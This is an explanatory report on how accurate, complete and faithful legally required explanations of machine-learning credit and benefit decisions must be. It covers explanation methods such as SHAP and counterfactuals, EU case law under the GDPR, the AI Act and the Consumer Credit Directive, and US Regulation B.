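# How accurate, complete and faithful legally required explanations of machine-learning decisions must be, and who can check them

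## What is a legally required explanation, and what would make it accurate, complete and faithful?

A legally required explanation is an account of a decision that a statute or regulation obliges an organisation to give to the person the decision concerns. Lenders, employers, online platforms and public bodies owe such explanations in various places, and many of them now make decisions with the help of machine-learning models, which are fitted to past data. In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice stating its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for "meaningful information about the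 logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and a Colorado statute will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The duty generally falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses a model to make decisions about people. Deployers have often bought their models from separate developers.

Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they work, either because they are too complicated or because their owners keep the workings secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin noted that the law left unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. These are separate requirements, as a very small example can show.

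Suppose a lender checks each applicant's file for late payments and high debt, and refuses credit to anyone who has either or both. One applicant has both, but the lender's refusal notice gives late payments as the only reason.

An explanation is accurate if what it states about the person's data, the model and the outcome is true. This notice is accurate because the applicant has paid late and the rule counts late payments as a ground for refusal. If a credit bureau had mixed up two people's records, the same notice would be inaccurate about the applicant, even though it correctly reported the data the model had received.

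An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the decision, and how much it must include depends on its purpose. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change before applying again. For understanding, one ground that was sufficient for the refusal may be enough. Contesting a decision means demanding, on stated grounds, that the decider revoke or reconsider it. This applicant could prove that the late payments belong to a namesake and still be refused because of the debt, which the notice left out. Someone who pays off the arrears and reapplies will be refused for the same reason. The notice is therefore incomplete both for contesting the decision and for learning what to change.

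An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model did with the inputs. Suppose the lender had written that the applicant moved house four months ago and that recent movers default more often. Both statements could be true, and many readers would find them convincing, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the rule doesn't use addresses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the power to convince "plausibility" and warn against confusing it with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in that situation. Accuracy and faithfulness overlap. If the lender had written "we refused you because you moved", the explanation would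 have been inaccurate as well as unfaithful, because it would have made a false claim about the model.

Like the two-flag rule, public benefit rules often give more than one reason to refuse the same applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) turned seven sets of rules into programs, including US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and computed every reason for every possible refusal. The housing rules bar a family from admission if it has net assets above $100,000 or owns a home suitable for it to live in. When both applied, the language model Gemma-4-12B gave only the assets as the reason. Its statement was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home. Two or more separate reasons apply in 2,204 of the 2,292 combinations of circumstances that lead to refusal under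 the housing rules, and in 2,176 of 3,108 under the food assistance rules. These are counts of possible cases, not real applicants, so they show that the rules make this problem possible but not how often it affects people.

### Accuracy of predictions, fidelity, and some unstable vocabulary

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means how often a model's predictions are right. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this from the accuracy of an explanation. If the refused applicant would have repaid every instalment, the lender's prediction was wrong, but a notice listing both flags would still explain that prediction accurately. A lender can also predict a default correctly but misreport the reasons for its prediction.

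Because a black box is hard to describe directly, analysts often fit a simpler surrogate model that imitates it, either overall or near one case. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same output as the original, and high fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Suppose that, among this lender's applicants, everyone with a flag happens to rent and everyone without one owns a home. A surrogate that refuses all renters will always give the same output as the two-flag rule. Its fidelity is 100%, but the explanation "we refused you because you rent" is still false. Rudin gives the example of models that predict re-arrest. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate built on race could imitate such a model fairly well even if the model does not use race directly.

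Technical authors do not use these words consistently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that the literature often uses faithfulness, truthfulness and fidelity interchangeably, and that some authors count completeness as part of fidelity while others keep it separate. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), uses "correctness" for faithfulness ("nothing but the truth") and "completeness" for how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). But one of its two kinds of completeness is agreement with the model's predictions, which is the same thing as fidelity. Phillips and colleagues write "explanation accuracy" where most specialists would write faithfulness. Arunkumar V uses "fidelity" to mean that an explanation names a rule that actually triggered the refusal,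 so the unhelpful housing explanation has perfect fidelity by that definition. A vendor's claim of "95% fidelity" or "complete explanations" therefore means little until the vendor says what it measured.

### How three common methods produce an explanation

Anyone can read the reasons for a refusal directly from the two-flag rule. For a black box, the deployer needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Most of the discussion concerns three such methods, and the two-flag rule is a good test of them because the right answer is known. The rule gives 1 (refusal) if the applicant has late payments, high debt or both, and 0 (approval) if the applicant has neither.

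*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a surrogate near a single case. LIME makes altered copies of the applicant's file, each with some features switched off, and runs the black box on every copy. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the real file. It then fits a simple formula to the black box's outputs, typically a sum in which each of a few features is multiplied by a number, and those numbers are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies z, where f is the black box and π(z) is the weight for nearness, subject to a limit on how many features g may use.

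The applicant with two flags has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each flag. If each removed flag halves a copy's weight, the best fit starts at 0.44 and adds 0.33 for each flag. The scores therefore depend on how the analyst chooses to weight nearness, a choice the applicant never sees. Neither sum is the rule, because for the real applicant they come to 1.25 and 1.11, which are not possible answers. Yet if everything above 0.5 counts as a refusal, both sums reproduce all four decisions, so their fidelity is perfect. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" and "locally faithful" for the same property, closeness to the model's behaviour near the case.

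SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, also gives each input a score. (Scores of this sort go by the name of feature attributions.) It borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The calculation starts from a baseline, puts in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the output moves at each step. Since the order can matter, it does this for every possible order and takes the average. With "no flags" as the baseline there are two orders:

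| Order | Added by late payments | Added by high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 1 | 0 |
| High debt first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The general formula for feature i is φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)], where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. With two features, each term has a weight of one half, so the value for late payments is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5, and the value for high debt is the same.

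The two scores add up to 1, the distance between the baseline and the applicant's result. Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy", but it concerns only the arithmetic and does not guarantee that an explanation is accurate in the ordinary sense. The scores also depend on the baseline. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output, so if the lender refuses 28% of applicants, each flag scores 0.36 instead of 0.5.

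The applicant could naturally read scores of 0.5 and 0.5 to mean that clearing the late payments would get them halfway to approval, when it would change nothing. A lender that refused only people with both flags would produce the same scores, but there the applicant could win approval by fixing either one. The scores are correct Shapley values in both cases, so the applicant cannot tell from them which case applies. Shanklin and colleagues encounter the same problem with adverse action notices. Because Shapley scores divide a joint effect among factors, a factor can rank lower on the list even when correcting it alone would remove the whole effect. Changing one factor at a time does not always solve this, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, that test attributes the penalty to neither.

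A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, without giving any scores. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of an income of £30,000 and would have offered one at £45,000. To find such a change, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered file x′ that brings the output f(x′) close to the desired result y′ while staying as near as possible to the real file x. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d measures distance, and raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues choose a distance that favours changing few inputs.

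The two-flag rule approves only files with neither flag, so the counterfactual has to change both: "With no late payments and no high debt, we would have approved you." If the applicant knows that this is the smallest change that works, they can infer that each flag was enough by itself for a refusal, which the Shapley scores could not show. They need to know it is the smallest change because the same sentence would also be true under the other lender's rule, where refusal requires both flags and removing either one would be enough for approval.

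Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals are deliberately narrow, since each shows only some of the inputs on which a result depends. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For one black student with a low predicted score, the nearest file with an average score had a higher exam result and "white" in place of "black", which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, but that does not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions.

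### The system, the decision and its justification

Specialists call a description of a whole model a global explanation and an explanation of a single output a local one. For example, a lender's statement "We refuse anyone with late payments or high debt" is global, while "Your file shows both" is local. With a rule this short, the local explanation follows from the global one and the applicant's file. With a black box it may not, because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a feature can matter greatly across the whole model and hardly at all in a given case. A deployer could therefore satisfy a duty to describe its system without telling a refused applicant the reasons for the decision.

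Even a good local explanation accounts only for a model's output, which may be only part of the decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts SHAP scores and counterfactuals for an imaginary case in which a bank grants credit if a model's risk score is below 0.5. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The study was small (nine questionnaires and six interviews), but its example shows the gap between output and decision, because SHAP can divide a score of 0.6 among the applicant's features without explaining why the bank set the threshold at 0.5.

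That question calls for a justification, which gives reasons that make a decision acceptable, whereas an explanation describes how the decision came about. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on contesting algorithmic decisions. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the European right to an explanation should cover both, because a technical account of a credit score often gives a consumer nothing to use. The argument has some merit, since an explanation can be faithful and still leave open whether the lender's reasons were acceptable. In one of Górski's examples, the explanation is that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards a rejection, which does not settle whether a lender may count age at all. But a justification cannot replace a faithful explanation, because a lender could defend a refusal with respectable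 reasons that its model never used. Shanklin and colleagues see this danger in US credit notices, where an innocuous stated reason could conceal a decision that rested on a protected characteristic. Justifications and explanations also need different evidence. Default rates across 100,000 past borrowers may justify using the two-flag rule, but they do not help an applicant who needs to know whose late payments are in the file. For similar reasons, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the information that justifies deploying a model from the information that individuals need.

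### Who could check

*Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on public-sector AI, distinguishes individual from collective challenges, and challenges in court from those outside it. The possible checkers differ mainly in what they can see. The refused applicant can check the notice's statements about personal data against bank statements, but cannot see what the model did with the data. A group of applicants, or a consumer organisation acting for them, can compare several notices. If someone with high debt and a spotless payment record was also refused, they can start to infer the missing half of the rule. An outside auditor allowed to run test files through the model could work out the whole two-flag rule from four files, but could not do this so easily for a model with hundreds of inputs. A regulator may have the power to demand the model and the lender's internal documents,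 and a court can order the parties to produce evidence and then rule on whether the notice met the legal standard. All of these checkers depend on the lender having kept the relevant records because, as *Record Sufficiency* points out, nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded.

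## What does European law require an explanation to say?

The GDPR's articles on automated decisions never use the word "explanation", and scholars disagreed for years about whether those articles give people a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, answered the question only in 2025.

### The wording of the GDPR

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) reproduces the relevant parts of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) requires an organisation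 that relies on a contract or consent to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but it does not list a right to an explanation.

Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, which lets people ask an organisation what it does with their data. The organisation must say whether it makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. If it does, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences of this decision-making for the person.

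Recital 71, in the preamble to the GDPR, lists the safeguards that should accompany automated decisions, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation's articles but do not create obligations of their own.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that these passages did not create a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The legislature had mentioned explanation in the recital but left it out of Article 22(3). The words "the logic involved" also appear in Articles 13 and 14, which set out what organisations must disclose around the time they obtain someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, the lender with the two-flag rule owed its applicants a general description of the system and nothing about their own refusals. Andrew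 Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their rights under the GDPR, including the right to contest. A general description often would not help, so in their view the binding articles already contained a right to explanation, whatever the status of the recital.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Before the Court reached that dispute, it had to deal with a gap in the rules on who owed the information. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores estimating how likely people are to make their payments, and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about it, the agency told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added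 that its customers made the actual decisions.

In December 2023 the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and rejected SCHUFA's view that only the lender had made a decision. Under that view, nobody would have owed OQ the logic of her score, because the lender generally does not know how the agency calculates it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) applied, and Article 15(1)(h) required the agency to provide information about the logic.

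The ruling concerns who must explain, and sets no standard for what the explanation must contain. Whether it applies depends on how heavily lenders rely on the score, which is hard for a refused applicant to prove because the evidence is in the lenders' files. The agency can also explain only its own score. If a bank refuses everyone below a certain score, the agency may not know why the bank chose that cutoff, so a complete explanation of the refusal may have to come from both.

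### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court addressed what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

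D&B had told CK her score and that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had forecast her behaviour. That decision became final, but D&B supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it considered that D&B had done its duty. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over.

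The Vienna court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data that D&B had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and the six months after CK's. This list would let her check the rest of the information. If D&B claimed, for example, that an age band earned a certain value, she could see whether other people's scores fitted the claim.

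The score that D&B had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. Given this discrepancy, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether information counts as "meaningful" only if the person can determine whether the decision was really based on it.

### "Actually applied": a demand for faithfulness

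The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that the information is mainly meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), and that they cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The Court also relied on Recital 71, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had considered too weak to support such a right.

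The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain the result. The word "actually" makes this mainly a requirement of faithfulness, in the first section's sense. It rules out both of the unfaithful explanations that section gives for the two-flag refusal, that the applicant had recently moved and that the applicant rents, because the decision rule uses neither fact.

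The Court did not discuss LIME, SHAP or any other technical method, so how close an approximation must be remains open. It did endorse official guidelines telling organisations to find "simple ways" of conveying the rationale or criteria, which could be cited in defence of approximations. But an account can be simplified either by leaving out detail or by describing a different calculation that is easier to follow. The guidelines support leaving out detail, but it is hard to see how describing a different calculation could satisfy the words "actually applied". The Court's treatment of CK's two conflicting results also suggests that it would not.

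The Court reasoned that if D&B had merely failed to give CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could obtain that profile through her ordinary right of access. But an explanation of why the actual result differed from the one D&B had disclosed falls within "meaningful information about the logic involved". D&B must therefore explain how it reached the actual result. An accurate account of the "equal weighting" calculation is not enough if a different calculation led to the refusal.

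The problem in CK's case was unusually easy to spot because the two results contradicted each other. If D&B had shown her a different calculation that also produced a bad score, nothing in the disclosure would have looked wrong. An explanation based on a high-fidelity surrogate creates the same situation, because the surrogate is built to match the model's results using a different calculation. The legal duty would be the same, but the person would have no obvious reason to suspect a breach.

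### How much the explanation must contain

On completeness, the Court interpreted "meaningful information about the logic involved" as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. It reached this view partly by comparing translations of the GDPR, which use words meaning "useful" (Dutch and Portuguese), "relevant" (Romanian) and "significant" (Spanish and Polish), and treating these meanings as complementary. But it also held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. When the Court summarised the questions from Vienna, it asked whether people could demand an "exhaustive" explanation, but it did not use that word in its answer.

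The explanation must at least let people understand which of their personal data the automated process used, and the complexity of a model does not excuse an organisation from this requirement. The notice that omitted high debt would fail even this modest test of completeness, because it would not reveal that the lender had used the debt figure.

The ruling on formulas covers only the "mere communication" of complex ones. The two-flag rule is also a formula, but a lender could state all of it in one sentence that any applicant would understand. For a complicated model, preferring intelligibility makes a score harder to check. The Vienna expert wanted the formula and the intervals partly so that someone could use them to recalculate CK's score. A short account in plain language is easier to understand, but gives the reader much less information for recalculating the score.

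For profiling of the kind in CK's case, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. For the applicant with two flags, a good version would be: "Clearing your late payments alone would have changed nothing, and neither would reducing your debt alone. If you had done both, we would have approved you." This explanation is faithful to the rule and contains everything the applicant needs to contest the decision or reapply.

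The suggestion is less helpful for a model with hundreds of inputs, because the Court did not indicate which changes the company should report. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that correcting one wrong entry in their file would have done the same. Describing a single change may also fail to show which data the process used, and the Court requires that separately. It would be safer for a company to list the data it used and describe the effect of several changes, including changes to any entry the person might dispute.

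### What the person can verify

The Vienna court had warned that the right would be "meaningless and useless" without a way to check the information, since any organisation could supply incorrect information. The Court of Justice addressed only part of this concern, pointing out that people can check the accuracy of their personal data under the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves, rather than under point (h). CK can therefore find out whether D&B had her correct date of birth.

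Her other problem was whether D&B's account of its reasoning matched what its system had done, which access to her own data does not show. The Court answered the Vienna court's question about this together with two others, without mentioning verification. It also did not comment on the expert's proposed list of comparison scores, which would contain other people's data. If a company believes the information it owes includes third parties' data or trade secrets, it must submit that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. European law thus requires companies to explain their decisions faithfully, but the judgment gives the person no general right to the material that would show whether they have.

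The Court also did not decide exactly what D&B must tell CK. According to a standard note in the Court of Justice's press release on SCHUFA, the national court must decide the case itself, in line with the Court's ruling, which also binds other national courts facing a similar issue. The Vienna court must therefore turn "procedure and principles actually applied" into a list of what D&B must disclose, and any other court that receives a similar claim will have to do the same.

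### Duties beyond the GDPR

Two newer laws cover decisions that the GDPR may miss. The new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (European Parliament and Council, 2023), applies to consumer lending. Article 86 of the AI Act covers a longer list of decisions. The Act's current text appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

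| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation behind the automated decision, including a credit agency if lenders draw strongly on its score | The creditor | The deployer |
| What triggers the duty | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
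| What the explanation must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied | The assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |

The directive's right to an explanation applies to credit decisions much more widely than the GDPR's, because the assessment need only "involve" automated processing. If a loan officer looks at a score, reads the file and makes up their own mind, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the applicant can still ask the creditor for an explanation. Applicants can also ask if they received a smaller loan than they wanted, not only if they were refused.

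The directive binds member states and not lenders directly, so consumers have to rely on the national laws that implement it. Member states had to adopt those laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

Article 18(8) requires the explanation to be "clear and comprehensible" but does not repeat the Court's phrase "actually applied". National courts will probably read a similar requirement into it, because the provision asks for an explanation of the assessment itself, borrows the GDPR's language about the logic involved and, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), imports rights from the GDPR. Recital 56 mentions "the main variables" (Council of the European Union, 2023), which suggests that a creditor may leave out minor ones. The creditor must also explain how the automated processing affected the decision.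 This could fill the gap that SCHUFA left, because a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score would have to disclose this. Article 18 does not define the "risks" that the explanation must include.

The creditor has the duty to explain, but in SCHUFA the Court observed that lenders generally lack information about how an agency calculates its scores. To comply, a lender that buys scores must now get enough of this information from the agency to explain them. Creditors must also document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used, so records should exist if someone later disputes the explanation.

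Under Article 18(9) of the directive, a creditor that refuses a consumer credit must inform the consumer without delay and, where applicable, disclose that the assessment was automated, that the consumer has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The consumer has to ask for the reasons, including the logic behind the assessment.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends beyond credit to every category of high-risk system in the Act's Annex III except safety components of critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems that filter job applications, decide admission to schools and universities, evaluate eligibility for public benefits, and set prices for life and health insurance. Like the directive, Article 86 applies even when a person makes the final decision, if that decision is based on the system's output.

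It is less clear what the deployer must disclose. Suppose an employer uses software to rank 200 applicants and a manager interviews the top ten. The employer might tell an unsuccessful applicant that the software ranked them 140th and that the manager considered only the first ten. That accurately describes the role of the system and, on a narrow reading, also gives the main element of the decision, but the applicant still would not know why they ranked 140th. Where the ranking effectively settled the outcome, a broader reading is more convincing, under which the main grounds for the ranking are also main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, goes further. BEUC wants explanations to enable people to recognise a violation of their rights, and its list of what deployers should disclose includes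 the purpose of the system and the specific data it used. This is BEUC's interpretation of Article 86, whose text contains no such list.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Before the Act was adopted, a contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, questioned what Article 86 would add if the GDPR already contained a right to explanation. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR clearly does contain one. Article 86 therefore adds little for solely automated decisions and most consumer credit. It will mainly be useful in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits, where an official or manager makes the decision after seeing a system's output.

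### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. Oxford Law Blogs contrasts this simplification with the stricter rules for consumer credit. The amendment is not yet law. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a consultancy's guide, reports that the parts of the package outside the AI Act are still in the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

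The part of the Omnibus on the AI Act became law as Regulation 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Article 86 unchanged but made the article's starting date harder to determine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general application date stayed at 2 August 2026, while the requirements for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is elsewhere, under "Remedies". *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, states that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply in August 2026. Article 86 therefore already applies, at least formally.

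The right in Article 86 may have nothing to apply to yet. It depends on a decision based on a "high-risk" system, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Article 111(2), in Osborne Clarke's version, also exempts operators, including deployers, from the Act for high-risk systems already on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless the system's design changes significantly from that date on. It is unclear which date this means, because different parts of Chapter III apply from different dates. But if it means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, the exemption covers every such system now in use, and Article 86 will have no practical effect before then.

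The exemption would also continue after that date. Public authorities must bring the systems they use into compliance by 2 August 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline. An employer that bought its ranking software in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could keep using it without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. A rejected applicant would have to rely on the GDPR, and show either that the software made the decision alone or that the manager drew strongly on its ranking.

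## What does United States law require an explanation to say?

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's right to an explanation. Whether people can demand reasons depends on what the decision is about and, increasingly, on which state they live in. The oldest and most detailed rules concern credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and section 1002.9 of the federal Regulation B sets out what they must contain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the regulation over from the Federal Reserve and reissued it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

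### What a creditor must state

Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A creditor cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. It must either send the reasons or tell applicants they have a right to ask for them.

The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that relies on a credit scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored. It must cite the real factors even if they look odd, and may not substitute reasons that sound more sensible. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which many applicants would not connect with repaying a loan. Because the reasons describe how the creditor reached its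 decision, they must be faithful to that process to be accurate. The European Court's phrase "actually applied" sets much the same standard, but the US rule has applied for decades.

Pre-printed forms make it easy to break this rule. Appendix C of Regulation B contains sample notices with lists of common reasons to tick, and warns creditors not to tick the closest reason if it is not the factor they used. In the appendix's example, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that reposts federal regulations, some creditors consider only references from banks and disregard those from finance companies. They must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". An applicant with excellent references from finance companies who was given the second reason would look for the problem in the wrong place.

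The commentary requires the stated reasons to match what the creditor considered, even if the creditor's information about the applicant was wrong. If a lender refuses someone because of late payments by another person with the same name, a notice giving "late payments" as the reason still complies with Regulation B. A different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), lets the applicant obtain the credit report and dispute the error.

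Under United States law, a lender must still give reasons when a person reviews the software's decision, whereas human review can remove that duty under Article 22 of the GDPR. The review only affects where the reasons must come from. For example, a lender's software might refuse applicants with scores below 600, approve those above 700 and send the rest to a loan officer. An applicant who scores 550 must receive reasons from the scoring system. If the officer refuses someone who scores 650, the commentary requires reasons from both the scoring system and the officer's review. If the software approves an applicant but an officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the software scored some of the same factors.

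The FCRA also requires a creditor that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. These factors explain the score, so they can differ from the principal reasons for the refusal. For example, a score may be low mainly because of recent inquiries, while the lender refuses the loan because of high debt. The commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA. The lender must give both explanations, whereas in Europe a court had to decide, in the SCHUFA case, whether the credit agency or the lender should explain a refusal based on a score.

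### Strict on accuracy, lenient on completeness

Under the commentary, creditors may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for their decision. They must also name any feature, such as a bankruptcy, that triggered an automatic refusal. In the two-flag lending rule, late payments and high debt each lead to automatic refusal. The lender considered both, so its notice must list both. The accurate but incomplete notice that gave only late payments would break Regulation B.

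The same notice would be lawful if the lender checked for late payments first and stopped as soon as it found any. It would refuse exactly the same people, but it would never consider this applicant's debt, so under the commentary it should cite only late payments. The applicant would learn that the debt is also a ground for refusal only when refused a second time. Under Regulation B, whether a notice is complete depends on what the creditor did, which may not include everything the applicant needs to know.

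The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". When a model uses many factors, this advice limits how much the applicant learns. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 700, and an applicant has 600 because each of ten factors lowered their score by 20 points. The lender accurately lists four of the factors. If the applicant fixes all four, their score rises to 680 and the lender refuses them again.

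Whether that notice is lawful depends on the meaning of "principal", which Regulation B does not define. If ten factors had equal effects, it is hard to see why only four would be principal, and a strict reader of the rule against omissions would want all ten listed. But a lender that lists only four can cite the CFPB's advice. The FCRA avoids this problem by setting a firm maximum, so a creditor may leave out a fifth key factor even if it mattered as much as the fourth.

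The advice makes sense for someone who wants to understand the refusal, since few people could do much with a list of thirty factors, but it makes less sense for someone who wants to contest it. If the seventh factor rests on a mistake in the file, the applicant would gain more from learning about that factor than from reading the first four.

A creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, a creditor may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people will guess correctly that their residence was too short. But a machine-learning model can penalise both unusually low and high values of the same input, so an applicant who reads "number of credit accounts" may not know whether to open accounts or close them. The commentary also allows more than one method of selecting reasons, so two creditors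 could lawfully give different reasons for the same score.

### What the CFPB said about complex algorithms

When a scoring system was a table of points, creditors could comply fairly easily by looking up where an applicant had lost the most. A black-box model has no such table. In May 2022 the CFPB said in Circular 2022-03 that a creditor must still give specific reasons, even if its algorithm was too complex or opaque for it to identify them accurately. A lender therefore could not lawfully use a model to refuse people if it could not find out why the model refused them.

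The CFPB noted in a footnote to the circular that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, that creditors must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, and that this may be impossible with less interpretable models. This is close to Rudin's criticism of explaining black boxes, but the CFPB did not require interpretable models or specify what would count as validation. Fidelity alone should not count, because the surrogate that refuses all renters would pass a fidelity test and still put a false reason in the notice.

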